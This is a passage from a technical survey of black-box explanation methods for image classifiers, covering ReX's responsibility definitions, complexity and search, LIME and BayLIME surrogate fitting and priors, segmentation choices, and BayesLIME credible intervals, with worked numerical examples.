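The formula alone scores the irrelevant pixel as highly as the others, so it is useless here. Adding the condition from the prose gives the 2021 definition if the unmasked picture is included, so a gets 1. If the unmasked picture is excluded, the scores match those from the 2026 definition, but only by coincidence.

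Two remarks elsewhere in the paper show which definition ReX probably uses. Chockler and colleagues write that a part that is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1, and that two parts that are enough only together have 0.5 each. Only the 2026 definition gives both numbers. The prose definition gives the same value in both cases, which is 1 if the unmasked picture counts and 0.5 if it does not. The tool probably computes sufficient responsibility, and the pseudocode, unchanged since 2021, is probably a leftover. As with DeepCover, only the source code can confirm this.

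### Why ReX approximates

In 2021 Chockler and colleagues called computing an exact explanation DP-complete, a result they took from work on general causal models. A DP problem combines an NP question (whether something exists that passes a quick check) with a co-NP question (whether nothing exists that passes another quick check). The 2026 paper proves that deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete. There is no NP part because one run of the classifier shows whether the set is sufficient. The co-NP part remains because the set must also be minimal, which means that no smaller part of it is sufficient, and a set of 1,000 pixels has about 10^301 subsets.

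The proof builds a classifier around an arbitrary logical formula. The classifier returns the label if either the formula is true or all pixels are visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the full picture gets the label, so the full picture is a minimal explanation. If the formula can be true, either some smaller set of pixels gets the label or the full picture does not get it, so the full picture is not a minimal explanation. A fast method for deciding whether the full picture is a minimal explanation would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is a standard hard problem.

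Masking the pixels of a set one at a time is not enough to show that the set is minimal. For example, a classifier of images with three pixels, a, b and c, might return its label only when a alone is visible or when all three are. Masking any one pixel of {a, b, c} then loses the label, yet {a} is enough. The problem is hard because uncovering more pixels can lose the label for some classifiers. If this never happened, the one-at-a-time check would be conclusive and the problem would be easy.

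Chockler and colleagues also state that computing sufficient responsibility is FP^NP[log n]-complete, which roughly means it takes a small number of queries to a solver for NP problems. This classification may be too low. Their proof treats each query as checking one given set, but the search has to determine whether any minimal set of a certain size contains the pixel, which appears to be harder. Exact computation is impractical in either case, so ReX approximates responsibility.

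### How ReX searches a picture

ReX first divides the picture at random into four rectangular parts. There are 15 ways to leave at least one part visible, including the original picture, whose label is already known. ReX runs the classifier on the other 14, which usually fit into a single batch, and gives each part a responsibility.

ReX then refines the combinations of parts that kept the label, by default only the one with the smallest area. If that combination is a single part, ReX divides it at random into four and repeats the procedure. If two parts are needed together, masking one would lose the label whatever happened in the other, so ReX leaves one part at its original values while it divides the other, and then swaps them. The part left visible gains no responsibility in the meantime.

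The search ends when the parts contain fewer than 10 pixels, when no combination keeps the label, or when all four parts have the same responsibility. The last case can occur when the evidence lies in the middle of the picture and each quarter contains an equal share of it. Such a division doesn't help locate the evidence, but a different one may. ReX therefore repeats the search from 20 random divisions and averages the results, which also makes the map less blocky than a single division would. The 2021 preprint used 50 divisions but stopped when a part was less than a tenth of the picture's height or width. For a 224 by 224 picture, that means a side of about 22 pixels, so the parts were far coarser than they are now.

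Chockler and colleagues follow the search on a photograph with a person in front of the middle of a bus. After one division, the map shows roughly the right areas in rectangular blocks. More divisions produce two peaks, one on either side of the person, and after 100 divisions the highest peak is around the rear tyre.

ReX divides a part's responsibility equally among its pixels before averaging, so a small part contributes far more to each pixel than a large part with the same responsibility. A quarter of the picture with a responsibility of 1/2 contributes 0.00004 to each of its 12,544 pixels. A part of 10 pixels with the same responsibility contributes 0.05 to each, or about 1,250 times as much. The values on the finished map therefore mostly reflect how often, and how far, the search narrowed down on a pixel, and are not responsibilities under either definition.

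The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible parts. This fails if an important pixel sits in a region that is otherwise irrelevant. Chockler and colleagues say they do not encounter this in practice because images are continuous. But a search that discards low-scoring regions early will seldom find an important pixel inside one, so the absence of such pixels from ReX's results is weak evidence that the assumption holds. Carter and colleagues used a different search and found sufficient sets made of scattered dots. ReX is unlikely to find such sets, although they also meet the definition of an explanation.

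Because ReX divides the image at random, it does not depend on fixed superpixels as LIME does. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans by Blake and colleagues (2025) in which LIME's explanations suffered because its superpixels had no medical meaning, a problem ReX did not have.

The number of classifier runs is at most proportional to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of parts in each division, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting divisions. For a 224 by 224 picture and the default settings, this product is about 16 million. That is the figure for a search that goes down to every single pixel, and actual searches are much shorter. If each round narrowed the search to one of four equal parts, seven rounds would get it below 10 pixels, and 20 searches would need about 2,100 runs, which is close to the 2,000 mutants DeepCover uses.

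Chockler and colleagues timed the tools on one graphics processor, each with its default settings. ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds to produce a map, RISE about 10, and most of the gradient methods about 3. Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. With the time to extract a sufficient set from the map included, ReX took about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM about 4. The tools generate different numbers of mutants by default, so these times compare the tools as distributed, not the efficiency of the underlying ideas. ReX is still fast enough to use on individual photographs.

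### Several explanations of one picture

A classifier may label a photograph as a cat from the ears and nose, from the tail and hind paws, or from the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern use this example to argue that each of the three sets is a separate explanation. They criticise Mothilal and colleagues' (2021) adaptation of Halpern's definition, which allows only the three sets combined. They compare this to an election in which one vote is enough to win and three people have voted for the winner. Any one of the votes explains the result, but under the adapted definition only all three together do.

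ReX's maps often contain several peaks. On a photograph of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four peaks and extracted a separate sufficient set from each. In the bus photograph, the rear tyre was enough by itself, but the explanation around the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one. The standard explanation omits the other sets because ReX, like DeepCover, stops at the first set that restores the label.

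That set can also mix pieces of different explanations, as DeepCover's can. In the earlier example with two interchangeable pairs of pixels, all four pixels have a responsibility of 1/2 under both definitions, so even exact scores do not show which pixels belong together. ReX's search examines combinations of pixels, but it averages the results into one number per pixel before extraction begins, which discards the information about which pixels work together.

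*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a tool, MULTEX, that extracts several sets of pixels from one responsibility map. The user can ask for sets that do not overlap or that overlap to a chosen degree. Some sets give the classifier more confidence in the label than the whole image does, presumably because they leave out pixels that count against that label. An earlier method, SAG, also searches for multiple explanations, but it uses a confidence threshold to decide what counts as an explanation. In MULTEX the threshold is optional and affects only the quality of the sets.

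Chockler and Kroening doubted the value of multiple explanations when they co-wrote the DeepCover paper, but the 2023 paper calls such explanations essential for understanding classifiers and uncovering subtle errors. The cowboy-hat photograph supports the later view, because a second explanation consisting of the hat would have disproved the suggestion that the network recognised only the face.

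### Whether pixels are independent

These definitions all assume that pixels are causally independent, so that changing one pixel does not change another. This simplifies the theory. Halpern's general definition of an explanation has a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause, and the latter requires some part of the explanation to belong to an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that when pixels are independent, the necessity clause follows from the other conditions, as long as some setting of the pixels gets a different label, so a tool only has to test for sufficiency and minimality.

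Chockler and Halpern assumed independence for convenience and wrote that it "in general, is not true in practice". Where there is a cat's ear, for example, there should be an eye below it. They suggested that good explanations will eventually have to take such connections into account. In the 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues refer readers to that earlier paper for a fuller discussion, but they argue that independence accurately describes images. A classifier works on data, and covering the ear in a picture does not change the pixels of the eye. Ears and eyes appear together in photographs because of how cats are built, but in the image file this is only a correlation. They accept that the assumption may fail for models that are claimed to learn causes or concepts.

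Chockler and Halpern's example is about the scene in front of the camera, whereas the later argument is about the image file that the classifier receives. The later argument is correct, almost by definition, for a method that edits the file and reruns the classifier.

However, independence does not make every edited image a useful test. Chockler and colleagues support their position with photographs in which they planted obstructions, and point out that these are valid images. An obstruction covers only part of the picture, whereas ReX's explanations mask all but 3–5% of it on average. Ordinary training photographs include many partly hidden objects, but probably very few are almost blank.

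### What a label on a nearly blank picture shows

A set of pixels that is sufficient on a blank picture may not explain much about why the full picture has its label. For example, a picture might have three pixels, where a is evidence for the label, b is evidence for a rival label, and c outweighs b. The classifier returns the label for a alone, for a with c, and for all three, but not for a with b. The only minimal sufficient set is {a}, so the sufficient responsibility of c is 0. Yet masking c in the full picture changes the label. The 2021 definition, which starts from the full picture, gives both a and c a responsibility of 1.

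Finding out how often this happens in photographs requires tests on pictures that are not mostly blank. Chockler and Halpern provide a suitable definition, in which an explanation must produce the label in every context in a given set, such as the picture and all its partly masked versions. In the three-pixel example, {a} fails because it loses the label when b is visible and c is masked. The explanation is {a, c}, which includes c, the pixel that ReX's definition leaves out.

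They also define a graded version, because few sets of pixels produce the label in every context. The first of its two measures is the probability that a picture gets the label after the set is inserted. For a cat's head, this is the share of all pictures that the classifier would label "cat" with the head pasted on top. A small head might produce the label only in the original photograph, in which case it would score close to zero. The second measure is the probability that changing the head's pixels could change the label of a picture that contains the head and is labelled "cat".

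Chockler and colleagues considered requiring sets of pixels that keep the label whatever the other pixels contain, but rejected the idea because it gives "significantly less intuitive results" for images. They cite the results of Anchors, an earlier method of this kind. But an intuitive explanation is plausible, not necessarily faithful. If the sets that keep the label in many contexts are large or look odd, they may still describe the classifier accurately.

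A different problem arises when the classifier already gives the blank picture the label being explained. A detector that answers "tumour" or "no tumour" may well answer "no tumour" for a completely masked scan, and the minimal sufficient set is then empty. Chockler and Halpern also see a problem with ranking the pixels, because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain and every pixel is equally important to its absence. They propose an explanation made of small dark patches, spaced so closely that the smallest detectable tumour could not fit between them. This works because tumours look light on the scans. Chockler and Halpern point out that no such patches could explain why a photograph contains no cat.

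## Fitting a local linear model with prior knowledge: LIME and BayLIME

DeepCover and ReX look for a few pixels that are enough for the classifier to give the label when the rest of the picture is blank. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead masks about half of the picture at a time and estimates how much each superpixel adds to the probability of the label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a simple formula may approximate a deep network's behaviour on variations of a single picture, even though no such formula can describe the network everywhere. LIME fits this formula, called the local surrogate, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. BayLIME fits the same kind of surrogate but combines the evidence from the mutants with knowledge from another source, such as a Grad-CAM map.

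### From mutants to coefficients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the LIME software works with its default settings. It first divides the picture into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels close to one another in both position and colour. In their experiments, this gave about 60 superpixels per picture. The software then creates 1,000 mutants. For each mutant, it flips a fair coin for every superpixel and either leaves the superpixel as it is or fills it with its mean colour. It runs the classifier on each mutant, records the probability of the label, and fits this surrogate:

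predicted probability = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βdzd

Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is masked, so βⱼ is how much showing superpixel j raises the predicted probability. Users usually see the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The mutants do not all count equally. A proximity kernel gives each one a weight that depends only on v, the share of superpixels still visible:

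w = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 × 0.25²))

The original picture has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.87 when a quarter of the superpixels are masked, 0.50 when half are, and 0.14 when three quarters are. The 0.25 in the formula is the kernel width, and a smaller width would make the weights fall faster.

The kernel is meant to make the surrogate local, but choosing which superpixels to hide by coin flip rarely produces a mutant that resembles the original. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of the mutants keep between 37% and 63% of the superpixels, and their weights range only from about 0.29 to 0.71. LIME's coefficients therefore describe how the classifier responds to a superpixel when about half of the picture is hidden. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make the same criticism in *GLIME* and argue that weights cannot make an explanation local if the mutants are far from the original picture.

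The software chooses the coefficients by weighted ridge regression, which minimises

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + r‖β‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the classifier's output yᵢ and the surrogate's prediction for mutant i, weighted by the kernel and added up over all mutants. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and its strength r is 1 by default. The solution is

β = (ZᵀWZ + rI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

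where Z has one row per mutant and one column per superpixel, W has the kernel weights on its diagonal, y lists the classifier's outputs and I is the identity matrix. The original method differed in some details. Ribeiro and colleagues turned masked superpixels grey, and before fitting the coefficients they used a selection procedure (the Lasso) to reduce the surrogate to a fixed number of superpixels.

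### What a linear surrogate cannot express

The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections returns its label when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible. If each pixel is its own superpixel, all 16 masks have equal weight, and there is no ridge penalty, then LIME's coefficients are 0.75 for a, 0.25 each for b and c, and 0 for d.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when all samples have equal weight, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is twice the difference between its RISE score (the average output when the superpixel is visible) and the overall average output. LIME therefore removes the baseline that remains in a RISE map, so the irrelevant pixel d scores 0.

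The intercept is −0.25, and the surrogate's predictions are as follows. Pixel d makes no difference to them.

| Visible among a, b and c | Classifier's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 |
| b or c | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 0 | 0.25 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and b, or a and c | 1 | 0.75 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 |

R-squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.73. The largest error occurs when a is visible but b and c are masked. The surrogate predicts 0.5 in this case, but the classifier never gives the label. A linear formula adds the same amount for b whatever else is visible, whereas b affects the classifier's output only when a is visible and c is masked. This happens in two of the eight settings of the other pixels, so b's coefficient of 0.25 is the average of an effect of 1 in those two settings and 0 in the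 other six.

With the default kernel, the coefficients become 0.93, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.003, and R-squared rises to 0.81. The kernel gives more weight to masks close to the full picture, where a is nearly always decisive. The irrelevant pixel's coefficient is no longer exactly zero because the weights make each pixel's visibility depend slightly on that of the others.

The fit can be much worse than this. In the example with two interchangeable pairs, where a and b together or c and d together are enough for the label, every pixel has a coefficient of 0.375 and R-squared is 0.57. The coefficients do not show which pixels form a pair, a limitation LIME shares with DeepCover and ReX. If a two-pixel classifier gives the label only when both pixels are visible or both are masked, both coefficients and R-squared are zero, even though masking either pixel of the full picture removes the label.

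Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the picture. They also pointed out that the choice of features can make an explanation impossible. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of visible and masked superpixels can explain why, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the mutants and showing the result to the user. This is good advice, because a heat map looks the same whether R-squared is 0.9 or 0.1. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's R-squared was close to zero on one example photograph.

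### Combining the mutants with a prior

The coin flips differ each time LIME runs, so the coefficients differ too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, ran LIME three times on a photograph that InceptionV3, an ImageNet network, had labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Each run used 100 mutants and took about 20 seconds on their machine, and the three explanations were noticeably different. More mutants would reduce the differences but take longer. BayLIME instead makes up for the shortage of mutants with a prior, an estimate of the coefficients made before the run.

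The derivation is standard Bayesian linear regression. The likelihood assumes that each output yᵢ follows a normal distribution around the surrogate's prediction. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is α times the mutant's kernel weight. The prior assumes that the coefficients follow independent normal distributions around a vector of prior means, μ₀, with precision λ. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, which is also normal, and its mean minimises

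α Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β − μ₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

μₙ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWy)

Let β̂ be the estimate from the mutants alone, which is LIME's formula with r = 0. Then ZᵀWy equals ZᵀWZβ̂, and the posterior mean becomes

μₙ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWZ β̂)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the LIME-style estimate. A larger λ means more confidence in the prior. A larger α means the outputs lie closer to a linear formula, which gives the mutants more influence. Adding mutants also increases their influence, because ZᵀWZ grows with every row of Z. With several superpixels the weights are matrices, so the prior for one superpixel can also affect the coefficient of another. The posterior also has a variance, which BayLIME does not use. BayesLIME, a method that another group developed independently, uses it to compute credible intervals.

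If the prior mean is zero, dividing by α gives LIME's ridge formula with r = λ/α. LIME therefore already has a prior mean of zero for every coefficient, and its default penalty of r = 1 corresponds to λ = α. If LIME's software uses each of the 16 masks of the four-pixel classifier once, with equal weights and no penalty on the intercept, this prior shrinks the coefficients by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. With 1,600 mutants, it shrinks them by only 0.25%. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore ignore the penalty when they analyse runs with 1,000 mutants.

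The penalty can dominate the fit if the kernel weights are tiny. Tan and colleagues analyse a kernel that, at a width of 0.25, multiplies a mutant's weight by about one ten-millionth for every masked superpixel. A mutant with half of 20 superpixels masked then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the mutants contribute almost nothing and the coefficients stay close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to this effect. Their diagnosis is correct for that kernel but does not apply to the cosine kernel, which Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default. The cosine kernel gives the same mutant a weight of about 0.5. Tan and colleagues propose drawing mutants in proportion to their kernel weight and then counting them equally. At a width of 0.25, however, this rule masks any given superpixel in only about one of every nine million mutants, so it needs a much wider kernel.

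The equivalence with ridge regression also explains why BayLIME without prior knowledge behaves like LIME. Both assume a mean of zero, and the only difference is that LIME fixes the ratio λ/α at 1 while BayLIME estimates it from the mutants. Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two in their consistency tests.

### A worked case with one superpixel

For a single superpixel and a constant kernel weight w, the posterior mean is

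(λμ₀ + αwSβ̂) / (λ + αwS)

where S is the sum of z² over the mutants. Zhao and colleagues simplify S to n, the number of mutants, which is right for standardised numerical columns in a table. A superpixel is visible in only about half of the mutants, so S is about n/2. (If the surrogate also has an intercept, the effective count is about n/4.)

Suppose the prior mean is 0.2, the mutants alone give an estimate of 0.6, λ is 20, and α and w are both 1. With 100 mutants, S is 50 and the posterior mean is (20 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6) / 70, or 0.49. With 1,000 mutants, S is 500 and the posterior mean is 0.58. The prior's share of the average falls from 29% to 4%.

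The result depends just as strongly on α. For the four-pixel classifier, the surrogate's average squared error is 1/16, which corresponds to an α of 16. With that value, 100 mutants raise the posterior mean to 0.59, and the prior hardly matters. This calculation understates the influence of priors on real pictures. With 60 superpixels and 100 mutants, the data determine some combinations of coefficients poorly, and the prior can still have a large effect on those.

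Calling the spread around the surrogate "noise" is also misleading. The classifier is deterministic, so the same mutant always gets the same output. The spread comes from fitting a linear surrogate to a nonlinear classifier. If BayLIME estimates α from the mutants, a worse linear fit lowers α, which gives the prior more weight and makes the explanation depend more on outside information.

### Three options and three sources of priors

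BayLIME has three settings, depending on how much the user claims to know in advance.

| Option | Prior mean μ₀ | λ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | zero | estimated from the mutants | estimated from the mutants |
| Partial prior knowledge | supplied by the user | supplied by the user | estimated from the mutants |
| Full prior knowledge | supplied by the user | supplied by the user | supplied by the user |

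When BayLIME estimates λ or α, it looks for the value that makes the observed outputs most probable. It starts from a guess and updates it until the value settles. Zhao and colleagues consider the partial option more practical than the full one.

Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of priors. One is a set of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. The prior mean for each feature is its average coefficient in those explanations, and λ is linked to the number of inputs. This makes sense for a table of house prices, where a column has the same meaning in every row, but the fifth superpixel of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and they give no rule for matching superpixels. They also concede that it is unclear how to decide which inputs are similar.

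The prior can also come from Grad-CAM. BayLIME averages the Grad-CAM values of the pixels in each superpixel and rescales the averages to the range of the surrogate's coefficients to get μ₀. For λ, Zhao and colleagues multiply the number of feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer by the ratio of that layer's side length to the picture's. InceptionV3 has 2,048 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells and takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so λ is 2,048 × 8/299, or 54.8. The same rule gives 68.5 for Xception and 64 for ResNet-50. With this prior, BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion scores when the number of mutants was moderate. However, using this prior means BayLIME is no longer a black-box method, because Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals.

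The remaining source is NeuralCleanse, a tool for detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in a network, that produces a chosen label whenever a small pattern called the trigger appears in the picture. NeuralCleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Because the reconstructed trigger may be slightly out of place, Zhao and colleagues spread its importance over nearby pixels and derive μ₀ from the result. They set λ to the number of classes. On two networks with backdoors, BayLIME's explanations overlapped the real trigger slightly better than LIME's.

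Like *BayLIME*, Peltola's (2018) *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* combines LIME with Bayesian methods. It explains a classifier that is itself Bayesian and carries the classifier's uncertainty into the explanation, but it does not use prior knowledge about which pixels matter.

### How well founded the values of λ are

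Zhao and colleagues interpret λ as a "pseudo-count", the number of mutants the prior counts as. They argue that each Grad-CAM feature map resembles a LIME mutant with some features switched on and others off. The ratio of side lengths is supposed to act as the kernel weight.

This analogy is weak. The 2,048 feature maps come from a single run on the unmasked picture, so they are not 2,048 observations of how the classifier responds to masking. Resolution is also different from proximity to the original picture. Even if some allowance for resolution is reasonable, nothing in the argument supports using a ratio of side lengths rather than a ratio of areas, and using areas would reduce λ for InceptionV3 from 54.8 to 1.5.

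Treating λ as a count has a further problem. In the formula, λ is the precision of the coefficients, so its value depends on the units of the output. Someone who recorded probabilities as percentages would need a λ 10,000 times smaller to express the same belief, but the recipe would still give 54.8. A prior that came from N earlier mutants would have a precision proportional to αN, so λ can be read as a count only relative to α, which BayLIME estimates separately for each picture.

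The recipe also does not account for Grad-CAM's accuracy. It gives ResNet-50 a higher λ than InceptionV3, although Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so its maps cannot identify superpixels that count against the label.

The values for the other sources are no better justified. NeuralCleanse compares one trigger size per class to decide whether a backdoor exists, but the number of sizes compared is little evidence that the reconstructed trigger is in the right place. Setting λ to that number would give the same quality of reconstruction a λ of 10 for a network with ten classes and 1,000 for an ImageNet network. Setting λ by counting similar inputs ignores how much their explanations agree, even though ten inputs with nearly identical coefficients support a much more confident prior than ten with widely scattered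 ones.

A better way to choose λ would be to measure the prior's errors. One could run LIME with very many mutants on a sample of pictures, compare its coefficients with the rescaled Grad-CAM values, and set λ to 1 divided by the average squared difference. A λ of 54.8 implies that the coefficients and the Grad-CAM values typically differ by about 0.135, which anyone with access to the network could check. The present values are best regarded as settings that worked in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

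### When the prior is wrong

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to BayLIME, which is that a bad prior may lead it to return an explanation that is "consistently and robustly bad". The prior mean does not depend on the random mutants or the kernel width, so giving it more weight makes explanations more consistent whether or not it is correct. In the extreme case, a method that always returned the prior mean would be perfectly consistent even though it ignored the classifier.

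This can happen with the four-pixel classifier. Suppose the prior mean is 0.75 for the irrelevant pixel d and 0 for the others, and λ/α is 20, one of the ratios Zhao and colleagues tested. If BayLIME uses each of the 16 masks once, with equal weights, the posterior means are 0.125 for a, 0.04 for b and c, and 0.625 for d. The irrelevant pixel ranks first, and repeating the run gives the same answer. With 100 copies of each mask, the posterior means are 0.71 for a, 0.24 for b and c, and 0.04 for d, close to the result without a prior. So enough mutants can correct a bad prior, but BayLIME is intended for cases where mutants are scarce.

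Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, because nobody knows the classifier's true behaviour. They regard a prior as evidence and consider it unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason. As in any Bayesian method, users should leave out sources proven to be untrustworthy. They should take care to derive priors from trustworthy sources, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a separate engineering problem. The paper also rejects choosing a prior because the resulting explanation looks good to people, which it calls cheating.

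They are right that uncertain evidence is still worth using, but their reply does not solve the practical problem. A Bayesian method has to weight evidence by its reliability, and BayLIME uses λ to do this. The recipes for λ do not measure reliability, so a user who knows that Grad-CAM is sometimes wrong still has no way to choose a λ that reflects how often.

BayLIME could also detect some bad priors by itself if it estimated λ for a prior mean supplied by the user, which none of its three options allows. The procedure it already uses to estimate λ without prior knowledge could be extended to this case, because it bases λ on how far the coefficients lie from the prior mean. If the mutants clearly contradicted the prior, λ would fall. This estimate would be unreliable with very few mutants, so it would also be sensible to run BayLIME with and without the prior. If the top superpixels differ,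 the explanation depends on the prior, and the user can spend more time on additional mutants.

### The choice of superpixels

The division into superpixels is also an assumption made before the first query, but using more mutants cannot correct it. If a source tag and a horse's hoof are in the same superpixel, no number of mutants will show which one matters.

Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the effect for a simple detector that gives its label only when every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If masked superpixels turn black and the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel has a coefficient of 1 and the others have 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of the p coefficients is about 1/2^(p−1). With equal weights, R-squared in the same model is p/(2^p − 1).

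| Superpixels that contain part of the shape | Coefficient of each | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Every row uses the same classifier and picture. A superpixel that contains only one pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as a superpixel that contains most of it. Coefficient sizes therefore can't be compared between segmentations, and a fine segmentation can make decisive evidence look unimportant.

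LIME's default masking is also poorly suited to its default segmentation. Quickshift produces superpixels of fairly even colour, and LIME masks each one with its mean colour. This leaves a patch of plain blue sky almost unchanged, so its coefficient may be close to zero even if the classifier relies on the sky. Masking with a fixed grey avoids this problem but creates conspicuous edges. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined the labels of 100,000 grey-masked LIME mutants of 200 pictures and found them heavily skewed towards a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". The paper also compared heat maps made with 50 and with 150 superpixels on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A version of LIME that fills masked areas with a generative model was about 200% more robust to this change than ordinary LIME on two of three similarity measures,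 so part of LIME's sensitivity to segmentation comes from the masking value.

More recent work replaces quickshift with networks trained to outline objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which mainly uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM outlines everything it can find, and DSEG-LIME discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels. It arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car's doors come under the car, and starts with the largest objects. Pixels outside every outline join the nearest segment. LIME then runs as usual, and the user can request a second round that divides the most important segments into their parts.

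One example is a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the network EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra". The first round highlighted the whole animal. The second highlighted areas with zebra-like patterns, which is a much more informative explanation of the label.

Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 pictures, adjusting them all to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 on average. They combined each with LIME, BayLIME and two other variants of LIME. With SAM's segments, masking the highlighted area changed EfficientNetB4's label for 72 to 74 of the pictures, depending on the variant. With the other algorithms, it changed the label for 33 to 44. For any given segmentation, switching variants changed the count by at most two pictures. Segmentation mattered far more than the regression method in this test, but Knab and colleagues ran BayLIME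 only without prior knowledge, so the test did not measure how much a good prior would help.

SAM's advantage is also partly due to the size and shape of its segments. A single SAM segment often covers the whole object, and masking all of it tends to change the label. When Knab and colleagues divided the most important objects into parts, the number of pictures whose label changed fell to between 45 and 52, compared with 39 or 40 for SLIC, a conventional algorithm. The conventional watershed algorithm did slightly better than SAM on the opposite test, which checks whether the highlighted area alone keeps the label.

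Object-shaped segments make explanations easier to read. In one study, 87 participants gave DSEG-LIME's explanations an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the next best segmentation. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Under the default settings, for example, a source tag of fewer than 500 pixels would not get its own segment, even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

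SAM can also fail to find any objects. In a photograph of a hermit crab barely visible against sand, it returned the whole picture as one segment, which leaves LIME nothing to compare. SLIC divided the same picture into usable pieces because it can draw boundaries without recognising objects.

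## Credible intervals for explanations: BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, use the posterior variance that BayLIME ignores to show how precisely the mutants determine each coefficient. They add no outside knowledge about which superpixels matter. Their method has two versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which differ only in how they weight the mutants.

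### The model and its posterior

BayesLIME has the same linear surrogate and normally distributed errors as BayLIME. The error for mutant i has variance σ²/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the mutant's kernel weight, so BayesLIME assumes more noise for mutants with smaller weights.

The coefficients and σ² both have priors. Given σ², each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². The error variance has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior with parameters n₀ and σ₀², which is equivalent to having already seen n₀ errors with an average square of σ₀². After N mutants, the posterior mean of the coefficients is

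m = V ZᵀWy, with V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

This is LIME's ridge formula with its default penalty of 1, so BayesLIME leaves LIME's coefficients as they are and adds an interval to each. The estimate of the error variance is

τ² = (n₀σ₀² + Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − m·zᵢ)² + ‖m‖²) / (n₀ + N)

and the credible interval for superpixel j is

mⱼ ± t × τ × √Vⱼⱼ

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n₀ + N degrees of freedom and is close to 1.96 for a 95% interval with many mutants. The width depends on τ, which grows with the surrogate's misfit, and on Vⱼⱼ, which shrinks as mutants accumulate.

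BayesSHAP replaces the proximity kernel with the weights from Kernel SHAP. When k of the d superpixels are visible, the weight is (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k superpixels from d. With these weights, the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

### Reading an interval

Suppose a superpixel has an estimated coefficient of 0.30 and a 95% credible interval from 0.22 to 0.38. Under the model's assumptions, the coefficient that the same procedure would reach with unlimited mutants has a 95% probability of lying in that range. If an interval contains zero, it is still unclear whether the superpixel counts for or against the label. If the intervals of two superpixels overlap heavily, their order in the ranking may well change with more mutants.

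The four-pixel classifier, which needs pixel a and at least one of b and c, shows where the width of the credible intervals comes from. The table uses equal weights, an unpenalised intercept and a negligible prior on the error variance.

| Pixel | Each of the 16 masks queried once | Each mask queried 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.90) | 0.75 (0.72 to 0.77) |
| b, c | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.27) |
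| d | 0 (−0.30 to 0.30) | 0 (−0.02 to 0.02) |

After one round there are no new masks left to sample, yet the intervals are wide, and the one for b includes zero. Another 99 rounds add no information about the classifier but make the intervals about twelve times narrower. This happens because the model treats the surrogate's errors as noise that averages out over repeated queries. The problem rarely arises with photographs, because 60 superpixels have about 10¹⁸ possible masks, so repeats practically never occur.

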